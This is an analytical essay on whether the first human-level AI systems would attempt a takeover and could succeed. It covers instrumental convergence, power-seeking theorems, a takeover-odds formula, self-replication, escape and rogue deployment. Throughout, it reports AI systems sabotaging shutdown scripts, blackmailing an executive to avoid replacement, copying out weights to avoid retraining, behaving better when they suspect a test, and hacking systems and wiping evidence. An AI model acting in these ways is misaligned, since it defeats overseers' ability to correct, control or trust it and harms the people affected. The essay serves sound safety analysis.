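# Would AI systems try to take over the world, and could the first few of them succeed?

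## The scenario and the premises it rests on

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world, by force or otherwise, and humans cannot reverse it. Researchers have described several ways it might happen. In one, the systems start out no smarter than people. Each is a human-level AI, meaning it can do almost any intellectual task a person can do working remotely at a computer. The first of these systems come to share the aim of taking power from humanity, and they pursue it by copying themselves and becoming more intelligent.

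Whether AI systems would try to take over the world and whether they could succeed are separate questions that require different evidence, though people often conflate them.

### From a finished model to a takeover

Suppose a company has just finished training a human-level AI. It now has a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. These are the strengths of the connections in a neural network, a web of simple processing units loosely inspired by brain cells. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes two main stages of training. Developers first spend weeks or months feeding the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model, partly by rewarding some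 outputs and penalising others. Anyone with the finished file and suitable chips can run the model.

The company now runs many copies of it at once from the same weights, and the number of chips is the only limit on how many can run. One copy might repair a bank's software while another reads chemistry papers. Most copies work as agents, which means each gets a task and software tools, such as a web browser and a memory store, then plans and acts over many steps without a person approving each one.

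The computing power used to run a trained model is called inference compute. Running one copy takes far less computing power than training the model did. The company still has the training chips when training ends, and it can use them to run copies. So the first human-level AI could soon be working alongside a large number of identical copies.

Now suppose that the training went somewhat wrong. Developers shape a system's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, and training adjusts the system's weights to produce behaviour that earns the reward. The system might therefore aim to pass the company's checks when the company wanted it to do good work, and the two aims could produce the same behaviour in every test. Such a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Misalignment need not involve malice, and much of it would just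 result in a bad product.

In the scenario, the AI's copies work out that they would achieve more of their goals if people could not retrain them or shut them down, so they do their jobs well and avoid suspicion. A few send the weights to outside servers and start new copies there without human approval, which is called self-replication. Copies running without their developer's knowledge or permission are called a rogue deployment. These copies earn money online, rent more chips and start still more copies. Some work on self-improvement, either by raising their own abilities or by building a more capable successor. Eventually there are so many copies, with so much money, equipment and human help, that every attempt to shut them down fails.

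A takeover in this sense requires AI systems to end up in charge, so it is narrower than "loss of control", the Safety Report's phrase for AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans could lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI systems disrupted things badly enough.

The scenario's starting point is no longer remote. As of December 2026, AI agents work in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Safety Report, which covers evidence from before December 2025, listed multi-day projects among the things most experts agreed AI could not do independently. The agents' abilities are still uneven, and none can yet do the full range of work that the definition of human-level AI requires.

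### How the idea developed

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, described the self-improvement half of the scenario in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He expected that putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one would lead to an "explosion". He thought the outcome could be utopia or human extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

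Six years later, Good (1965) gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The blog flyingpenguin reprints the passage and his next remark, that it is curious how seldom anyone makes this point outside science fiction. He did not explain there why a machine might not be docile.

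Steve Omohundro offered one in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In a 2008 talk, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrated it with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot resists being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It takes space, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, regardless of whom this hurts. It works on its own software, because a better algorithm improves every later game. It also tries to break into other machines and copy itself. Omohundro said it behaves like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

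Nobody gave the robot any of these further aims. They are instrumental goals, wanted as a means to something else. The thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some of them is now called instrumental convergence. Omohundro described these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves designers some room to prevent them. A robot with a drive to resist being switched off would not necessarily succeed.

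Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) described how a machine might take over. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to its sixth chapter, lists the "superpowers" that would help it do so: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. In the takeover scenario, researchers first build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself, until it contributes more to its own improvement than they do and an intelligence explosion follows. The AI then prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if necessary. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset.

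If an AI had the superpowers, there would be little doubt that it could take over. The dispute is over whether extra intelligence would give it that much power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the guide quotes, objected that Bostrom had compared the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis wrote that it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse, but it does not run the world.

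Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, avoids this dispute by assuming AI systems with only roughly human abilities. Karnofsky considers what a very large number of them could do. He estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Many of them might have the skills of scientists, software engineers or quantitative traders. They could earn money, do research and multiply until they rivalled humanity in numbers and resources. Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

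He does not explain in this essay why AI systems would want to overthrow humanity. He asks readers to grant that, "for some weird reason", people consistently design AI systems that coordinate with each other to try to do this, and he works out what would follow. He defends this order by arguing that few existing things could end civilisation if they tried, so anyone who accepts that AI could do it should be worried before hearing any theory of its motives. That seems a fair reason to look hard at motive. But he is assuming a lot, because the systems must be both hostile to humanity and willing to cooperate with each other, even when rival companies and governments run them.

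Unlike a single superintelligence, human-level copies would also have to coordinate with each other, and their success would depend on how many of them there were.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument for a takeover by human-level AI systems needs the following.

1. The systems have goals for which power is useful.
2. Copying themselves and improving themselves are good routes to power.
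3. The systems act together.
4. There are enough of them, or a few of them can become many.
5. They can then overcome the resistance of humans, and of any AI systems still working for humans.

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the problem differently, giving six premises for a more general argument, each conditional on the ones before it: (1) by 2070 it becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power in high-impact ways; (5) this scales up until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered; and (6) that outcome is an existential catastrophe.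 At least half of Carlsmith's argument is about whether anyone would build and release such systems, which the five premises above take as given. Those premises also commit to a more specific route. Carlsmith puts less weight than some writers on AI systems that improve themselves, which is half of the mechanism in this scenario.

The premise about goals concerns only motive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of published accounts of how humans might lose control of AI, finds that an argument by Dung relies on instrumental convergence for this step: a misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so helps with a wide range of objectives. The premise about copying and self-improvement is also mostly about motive, since it concerns what a system that wanted power would choose to do. The premises about numbers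 and the final contest concern ability.

Acting together takes both motive and ability. The systems have to prefer cooperating with each other to serving their separate users, and they have to manage it without people stopping them. Some evidence on this now comes from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines.

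Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, divides the problem the same way in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. For him, the key question is whether it would choose to, and he doubts that anyone can settle that from first principles. But his geniuses outdo Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so his confidence in their ability does not carry over directly to a population of AIs at the level of ordinary remote workers.

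The argument needs all five premises to be true of the same systems at the same time. Hundreds of millions of copies that do what people ask are just a large workforce. A single misaligned copy that cannot multiply and gets no help from other systems is a security problem that a company can probably deal with. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would arrive at about 33% for all five (0.8^5), and someone who gave each 50% would arrive at about 3%. Carlsmith did the same calculation with his own six premises and got roughly 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. He raised this to more than 10% a year later, and he called the estimate highly unstable. A low figure for the five premises would also cover only this route to takeover, and AI systems might take power without copying themselves.

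An AI's motive to take over depends partly on its ability to do so, so it would be a mistake to estimate the two separately and then multiply. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI which could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity is less of a danger than the analysis of very powerful systems suggests, because it is less likely to win and also has less motive to fight, since cooperation looks better by comparison. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith argues that if a system could take over the world very easily and by many different paths, seeing even some value in doing so might be enough to tip the choice. Where takeover is hard, the usefulness of power is a much weaker reason to expect an attempt. Whether the system would try then also depends on how likely it is to succeed, what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would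 be for it, and how well it could do by behaving.

This makes the motive premises harder to defend for human-level systems than for Bostrom's superintelligence, at least in the early days when copies are few and people can still switch them off. It also limits what anyone can learn from the good conduct of present systems. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* treats a realistic chance of success, as the AI sees it, as part of what makes a takeover attempt rational. A system with no such chance has little reason to try, whatever its goals, so its good conduct is weak evidence of what it would do with better odds. Testers can get around this by giving a model a fake chance of success, but the Safety Report notes that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

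## Why many different goals would favour taking power

An AI could come to want power without anyone training it to, because power helps with so many goals that a system might seek it even while pursuing a harmless one. This argument is partly right, but whether it supports a prediction of takeover depends on what the system wants and how well it could achieve that without fighting anyone.

### From playing chess to gathering resources

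Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot resists being switched off because it can't play chess while it is off. Omohundro (2016) gives roughly this summary of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. The robot would resist even if it had no fear of death, because it chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the most good chess.

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro used an argument from economics to explain why AI systems would choose actions by their expected utility. Suppose an agent would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It will keep driving from city to city, wasting time and energy without becoming better off by its own standards. A theorem about rational choice says that an agent can rule out such losses only if it acts as though it gives each outcome a number, called a utility, and picks the action with the highest average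 utility, weighted by how probable it thinks each outcome is. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them. He also expected it to guard its goals, because a book-loving agent persuaded by an arsonist to love burning books would go on to destroy the things it now values.

Bostrom (2012) gave the standard statement of the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi, for example. This makes final goals hard to guess, but Bostrom thought some intermediate goals would be easier to predict. He expected a wide range of agents to want to survive, keep their present final goals, become more intelligent, develop better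 technology and acquire resources. *Instrumental Convergence* (If Anyone Builds It), a web page that accompanies a book on superintelligence, compares this to driving, where people have many destinations but almost all of them sometimes have to stop for fuel.

Bostrom attached conditions to his list that matter a lot for human-level AI. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. More resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to gather and use them, or for one that competes with others of similar power. The first human-level AI systems would be in roughly this last position, since they would share the world with billions of people of similar ability who own nearly everything in it. Bostrom's most dramatic predictions, such as an AI that sends self-reproducing probes across the universe to collect matter,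 are about a superintelligence with no rivals.

Instrumental reasons can also favour good behaviour, at least for a while. Bostrom's pi calculator might help people because that gets the most digits calculated. But if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn", even if it bore no malice towards anyone.

Some prominent scientists think this argument projects human drives onto machines. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker wrote that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then director of AI research at Facebook, wrote that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist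 Stuart Russell quotes them both and replies that a machine will acquire such desires as subgoals of whatever objective people give it, even if nobody builds them in. Death is not bad in itself for a machine, but it would make the machine's objective hard to achieve.

I think Russell is right about self-preservation, since a system can have a reason to stay on without any instinct to do so. But his list of subgoals ranges from self-preservation to taking over the world, and the same reasoning gives weaker support for takeover, which would take far more effort than staying on until the end of a chess game and would probably fail. Russell's reply also assumes a machine that pursues a fixed objective, which he calls the "standard model" of AI and wants researchers to replace.

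### A mathematical version

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle part of this dispute with a proof. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decision-making. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions an agent can take, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. A policy tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most total reward after discounting.

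They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many different reward functions it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the total reward that the best policy earns starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can't control it. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

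Consider a small example, simplified from one in the paper. A robot can choose "off" or "on". Off leads to a single state that it can never leave. On leads to a room with two doors, A and B, and the robot can go through either one and stay there for good. Nobody knows what the robot values, so let the reward for each state be a random number between 0 and 1. Such a number averages 1/2, so off has a power of 1/2. From the room, the robot can pick the better of A and B. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so the room has a power of 2/3.

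Three fixed rewards, say 9, 5 and 1, can be assigned to off, A and B in six ways. In two of them, off gets the 9, and a patient robot would switch itself off. In the other four, the 9 is behind one of the doors, so the robot would stay on. With 99 doors, off would get the highest reward in only 1% of the possible assignments.

The theorem generalises this to any two actions where the futures open to an agent after the first include a copy of those open to it after the second, meaning that relabelling the states would turn the second set into part of the first. If the agent cannot reach those futures by another route, the first action is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second. A related result covers agents so patient that they care only about their average reward in the long run. For most arrangements of the rewards, these agents do best to avoid ending up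 in any one particular state, which gives them a reason to avoid permanent shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player who dies is stuck on one "game over" screen, whereas a player who survives can reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones that look nothing like the game's own scoring.

However, the action that leads to more power is not always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Seeking power would usually be a detour in that case, because an agent that already knows its goal can often pursue it directly.

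The proofs also cover only optimal policies, in worlds with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but acknowledge that real trained systems are rarely optimal. They conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal policies would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, disempowers anyone else.

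### What the theorem leaves open

The robot with two doors has a reason to stay on, but there is nobody else in its world to overpower. An AI trying to disempower humanity would probably resist shutdown, but an AI could also resist shutdown without trying to disempower humanity. This is the first of five objections to such proofs that Thorstad (2024) raises in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

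Another objection is to the word "most". The theorem counts every way of shuffling the rewards, but developers do not choose a system's goals by shuffling. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a man who can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles that favour a crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about how hard training is, which their theorem cannot establish.

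Thorstad's best objection is a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland over staying in the real world. One response is to accept this, in which case engineers have an easy way to make dangerous systems harmless. The other is that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as one state because they are much the same. But then we can't infer much about what the agent would do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown depended on counting them. I find this objection hard to answer because the number of states in a situation depends a lot on how someone chooses to describe it.

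Thorstad also objects that these models describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to take account of any reason not to. This objection seems weaker to me, because an agent can understand that people consider something wrong and still not care, as the orthogonality thesis implies. Thorstad grants that such agents are possible but wants an argument that developers will build them.

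In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow challenges Bostrom's thesis more directly by distinguishing what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he does not try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might well fail. So even if power would be useful to nearly every AI, that does not show that nearly every AI would pursue it.

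Gallow explores what an AI would pursue by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are picked at random. In a one-off choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. When she has more options, or several choices in a row, she is more likely to favour actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or lead to further choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence.

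Gallow shows that a bias towards further choices can favour risking death over staying safe. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans involve pulling the trigger at least once, so if her desires are random, she will probably pull it. The bias might also count against removing humans, because other agents force decisions on her and she might have fewer choices to make without them. Even when there is a bias towards an outcome, that outcome can remain very unlikely. For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

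Gallow's result about one-off choices tells us little about resources, because resources are useful for later choices and a one-off choice is followed by none. His results about sequences of choices matter more. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further than Gallow and argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. If that is right, then even goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that holds up best in Gallow's analysis, is in doubt.

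### When takeover would be the best plan

People often run together three claims about power:

- Some power is useful.
- More power is always better.
- Taking over the world is the best available plan.

Hardly anyone disputes that some power is useful. Thorstad says he very much hopes to be paid every month.

Gaining power usually has drawbacks, so more of it is not always better. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources delays the milk. Bostrom points out that even an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use unlimited resources to keep checking that it had made 32, but he says this holds only if the extra resources have no relevant drawback for the AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that a nation-state can seek power without trying to destroy every rival, partly because it may care at least a little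 about the people who live elsewhere.

The claim about takeover is much stronger than either of the others, because it compares takeover with everything else the AI could do. The simplest version of the comparison has two options. The AI can cooperate, which is worth C to it. Or it can attempt a takeover, which is worth W if it wins and F if it fails. If its chance of winning is p, the attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)F on average. This is more than C only when

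p > (C − F)/(W − F).

If winning gives the AI everything it wants (W = 1) and failing gives it nothing (F = 0), the chance of winning has to be greater than C.

An AI might want to keep a bank's software running well. Cooperation might be worth 0.95 to it out of a possible 1, since the bank wants the same thing and will pay for the computers. The AI should attempt a takeover only if it is more than 95% sure of winning, and it would gain at most the remaining 0.05. Another AI might want to pursue its own research programme, with people willing to give it only some of the equipment it needs. Cooperation might be worth 0.6 to this AI, so it would need a better than 60% chance of winning. A third AI might want to turn as much of the universe as possible into paperclips. Humans will never agree to that, and whatever they do allow might be worth 0.001. For this AI, any chance better than one in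 a thousand makes an attempt worthwhile, unless waiting for better odds would be better still.

So the argument depends on AI systems having ambitious goals that are hard to satisfy, not just goals that power would help them achieve. The paperclip AI and the bank AI could both use more computers, but their thresholds for attempting a takeover differ by a factor of 950. Human-level systems would have a low chance of succeeding at first, so only the most ambitious goals would make an attempt worthwhile.

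An AI that cares about people needs better odds before it attempts a takeover, because winning is worth less to it if people suffer. If the research AI counts the harm done by a successful takeover as a loss of 0.5, the value of winning falls from 1 to 0.5. It would get 0.6 by cooperating, so it would not attempt a takeover even if it were certain to win. Thorstad gives the same reason for not robbing banks. He has plenty of uses for the money, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law. But a little concern for humanity is not much protection against a very ambitious goal. The same loss of 0.5 would barely affect the paperclip AI, which would still attempt a takeover at odds of about one in 500.

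The formula also shows that an AI with modest goals could have a reason to fight. If the bank AI learns that its developers are about to retrain it to want something else, cooperation might be worth only 0.05 to it, and a 6% chance of success would be enough. It could also try to prevent the retraining by escaping, lying or sabotage, and it would probably prefer these options because they might be easier than taking over the world.

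### Whether training produces such goals

This calculation applies only if the AI is the right sort of agent. In Carlsmith's framework for power-seeking, the AI must be able to make plans, and those plans must drive what it does. It must also care about the consequences of its actions far enough into the future for power to be useful. An AI that wants to fix a bug by this evening gains nothing from having power next year. Companies are training agents to work on longer and longer tasks, which probably pushes the agents to plan further ahead, but planning for a task that takes several days is still far from pursuing a goal that takes decades.

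Training can produce goals that nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves, so when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for keeping few unwatered tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head. But these are small mistakes in very simple systems. Thorstad points out that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, and nobody would need to worry about it. To attempt a takeover, an AI would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or care about something else so much that it outweighs that concern.

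Ajeya Cotra (2022) gave a well-known argument that ordinary training could lead to an AI takeover, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, with people rating its work. The raters make mistakes, so Alex sometimes earns a higher rating by misleading them than by being honest. Training therefore favours a model that does whatever gets the best ratings, and such a model behaves well whenever bad behaviour might be caught. Later, many copies of Alex do research that people can no longer follow. Cotra argues that Alex might then do better by taking control than by continuing to earn people's approval.

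How dangerous Alex would be depends on which goal it had learned. If its goal were a good rating on the current task, cooperating would achieve nearly all of it. If its goal were the highest possible ratings for as long as possible, with no chance of anyone changing them, controlling the computers that store the ratings could achieve far more than cooperating. The raters' mistakes explain why Alex might learn to deceive people, but they do not by themselves explain why it would learn the more ambitious goal. Cotra's title also limits the claim to AI developed "without specific countermeasures", and developers do use some.

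In January 2026, Amodei rejected the strong version of a similar argument, which holds that an AI trained on many varied tasks learns that gaining power helps with all of them, applies that lesson in the real world and inevitably tries to take control. He calls this "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people mistake for proof. He thinks one of its most important hidden assumptions is that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He says Anthropic's research shows that models are much more psychologically complicated. They pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and personalities from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these. Training can also teach a model how to go about its work, so it does not have to derive its methods from its goals.

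But Amodei also rejects the view that an AI, like a robot vacuum cleaner, could not develop an impulse to turn on humanity. He points out that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating, although their developers wanted none of these. He also suggests several routes to disaster that do not depend on power being useful. A model might have read so many stories about AI rebellions that it expects to rebel, or it might decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals. It might also have the personality of an "evil mastermind" and enjoy power for its own sake. A model like this could attack people even if cooperation would serve most ordinary goals well.

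I think Amodei is right that nobody can get from "power is useful" to "AI will seek to rule" by reasoning alone. But his alternatives are also speculative, and he does not claim to know how likely they are. Researchers can at least partly test how models behave when they could gain from misconduct.

### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let a computer shut them down (*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, 2025). It gave them a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could prevent this by altering the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 out of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 out of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In a later paper, Palisade found that some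 newer models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs under certain conditions.

This looks like Omohundro's chess robot, but the models had been told to finish the problems and may have treated the shutdown as one more obstacle. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) by telling models clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The resistance disappeared, whereas a system determined to survive would presumably have kept resisting. But instructions in real use are often unclear, so a model could still disable a shutdown script out of confusion.

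*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several companies for more harmful behaviour. In one scenario, a model managed email for a fictional firm and had the goal of promoting American competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway.

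That last finding counts against one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked the model GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not and gave good moral reasons. Thorstad took this as a sign that language models are less prone to pursue a badly specified goal at all costs. But a model can give the right moral answer in conversation and still do the wrong thing when acting as an agent.

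The blackmail scenario was contrived. Anthropic left the models few ways to protect their goals apart from blackmail, and planted the evidence of the affair where they would find it. In terms of the calculation above, this made cooperation nearly worthless and success quite likely. Anthropic also said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. So the results show that some models will do serious harm when the incentives are arranged this way, but not how often such situations will arise. Blackmailing one executive is also far less extreme than trying to overthrow humanity.

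Some of the models may also have suspected a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said it believed the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This suggests that the contrived setting may have made the models behave better. Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never misbehaved in similar tests, but it often said that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, some of the bad behaviour came back.

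## Copying itself as a means to other goals

An AI system could have three reasons to copy itself onto other machines, as Omohundro's chess robot tries to do. A copy elsewhere can keep running if the original is shut down. More copies can do more work. And if developers retrain the original to want something else, a copy they can't reach will still have the old goal. The strength of these reasons depends on what the AI wants, and they look weaker for a system whose developer already runs thousands of copies than for a single robot.

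### What a copy preserves

A copy running from the same weights has the same abilities and learned goals as the original. It lacks the original's notes and the record of its current task unless those files are copied too.

For many goals, it doesn't matter whether an AI counts as surviving when the original stops and a copy carries on. If its goal is to keep a bank's software running, a copy can do the repairs as well as the original, so the AI has no reason to care which one does them.

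An indexical goal is different, because it refers to the agent itself. Suppose one copy, A, wants "my task to pass" and starts another copy, B. B's goal is worded the same way, but "my" now refers to B. A gains nothing when B's task passes, and if they need the same chips, A has created a rival. A might still want B's help with A's task, but B would need a reason to give it. Once A's task has passed, A also has no use for a copy as insurance against shutdown.

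A goal like "I survive" is ambiguous, because "I" could mean the running program, the weights, or a character that the weights can play. An AI that identified with its weights could count a copy as its own survival, but one that identified with the running program would still have a reason to resist being switched off, even if copies of it existed. Nobody knows which of these goals training would produce, if any. But training usually rewards a model for its performance on the current task, so indexical goals are a real possibility, and an AI that had them would have much less reason to copy itself.

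### Why copy itself if thousands of copies already exist?

Companies start and stop copies of their models all the time. If one computer fails, copies on other computers keep running, so a widely used AI already has most of the protection that the chess robot lacked. But its developer can retire or retrain the model everywhere at once, and only copies outside the developer's control would protect it from that. Making them is risky because a developer who discovers one unauthorised copy has a strong reason to shut down the rest.

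The argument from labour has a similar gap, because an AI whose goal differs from its developer's might get more work done towards that goal by staying than by escaping. Escaped copies could work on it full-time, but there might be far fewer of them. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 copies, and the AI could afford to run only ten after escaping. If each of the 10,000 could secretly spend 0.5% of its time on the AI's project, together they would do the work of 50 full-time copies, on better computers and at no cost to the AI. Escaping would be the better plan only if the developer's monitoring made this difficult, or if the AI expected to lose its position soon.

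Protecting a goal from retraining is the strongest of the three reasons for an AI to copy itself, because a single copy is enough and the developer's own copies don't help. There is some experimental evidence that models can act on this reason. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The researchers had set up both the threat and the opportunity, so the results don't show how often a model would try this unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication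 in its evaluations.

Models may also copy themselves for more ordinary reasons. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressures when they had access to a cluster of computers. A human administrator might also start more copies of a service when it is overloaded. Such behaviour could still become uncontrolled, but it is weak evidence that a model seeks power.

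### What self-replication requires

To set up further copies without its developer's approval, an AI system needs:

- **The weights.** Anyone can download those of an open-weight model. Companies guard the weights of their best models.
- **Chips that can run them.** The larger the model, the fewer computers are suitable.
- **Money or stolen access.** The AI has to rent the computers or break into them.
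- **Persistence.** The copies have to keep running after people start looking for them.

Renting the hardware to run a smaller model is not very expensive. By Air and colleagues' figures, Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion learned numbers, or parameters, runs on one data-centre chip that costs $1–2 an hour. Running one copy continuously would therefore cost roughly $9,000–18,000 a year. A larger model in the same study, Qwen3.5-122B, needs two chips of a more powerful type, which together cost $5–8 an hour, or roughly $44,000–70,000 a year. A human-level AI could presumably earn that much, but it would probably be a much larger model and cost more to run.

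### Break-ins, break-outs, escape and covert work

News reports often describe any unauthorised act by an AI as "going rogue". In October 2026, the researcher Oliver Sourbut separated four things that this phrase can mean:

- **Breaking into a system:** an agent gets into a computer it has no permission to use.
- **Breaking out of a test environment:** an agent gets past the barriers that testers put around it.
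- **Full escape:** a model's weights end up on computers its developer doesn't control, and copies run there.
- **Covert work inside an organisation:** copies stay on the developer's computers and secretly pursue a project of their own.

Sourbut counts break-ins and break-outs as having happened, and full escape and covert work as hypothetical.

According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in a July 2026 hack and used stolen credentials to enter part of Hugging Face's systems, which might have held the answers to their test. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the UK Institute had found agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model creating fake profiles, attacking service providers and then wiping the evidence.

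Fortune also quotes a sceptic who thinks the language of "going rogue" is risky and said of the agents in an Anthropic case that "they were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That seems too generous to an agent that attacks a company nobody told it to attack, but it is a fair point about motive. An agent that breaks in to find the answers to a test has no obvious use for a copy of its weights on somebody else's computer, so these incidents are better evidence of ability than of any wish to replicate.

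An AI would also have different reasons for full escape and covert work. Escape would prevent its developer from switching off every copy, while covert work would let it get labour from chips the developer already has. Both are rogue deployments, and Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* suggests classifying possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. That distinction matters for safety because a company's monitoring covers only the copies it knows about.

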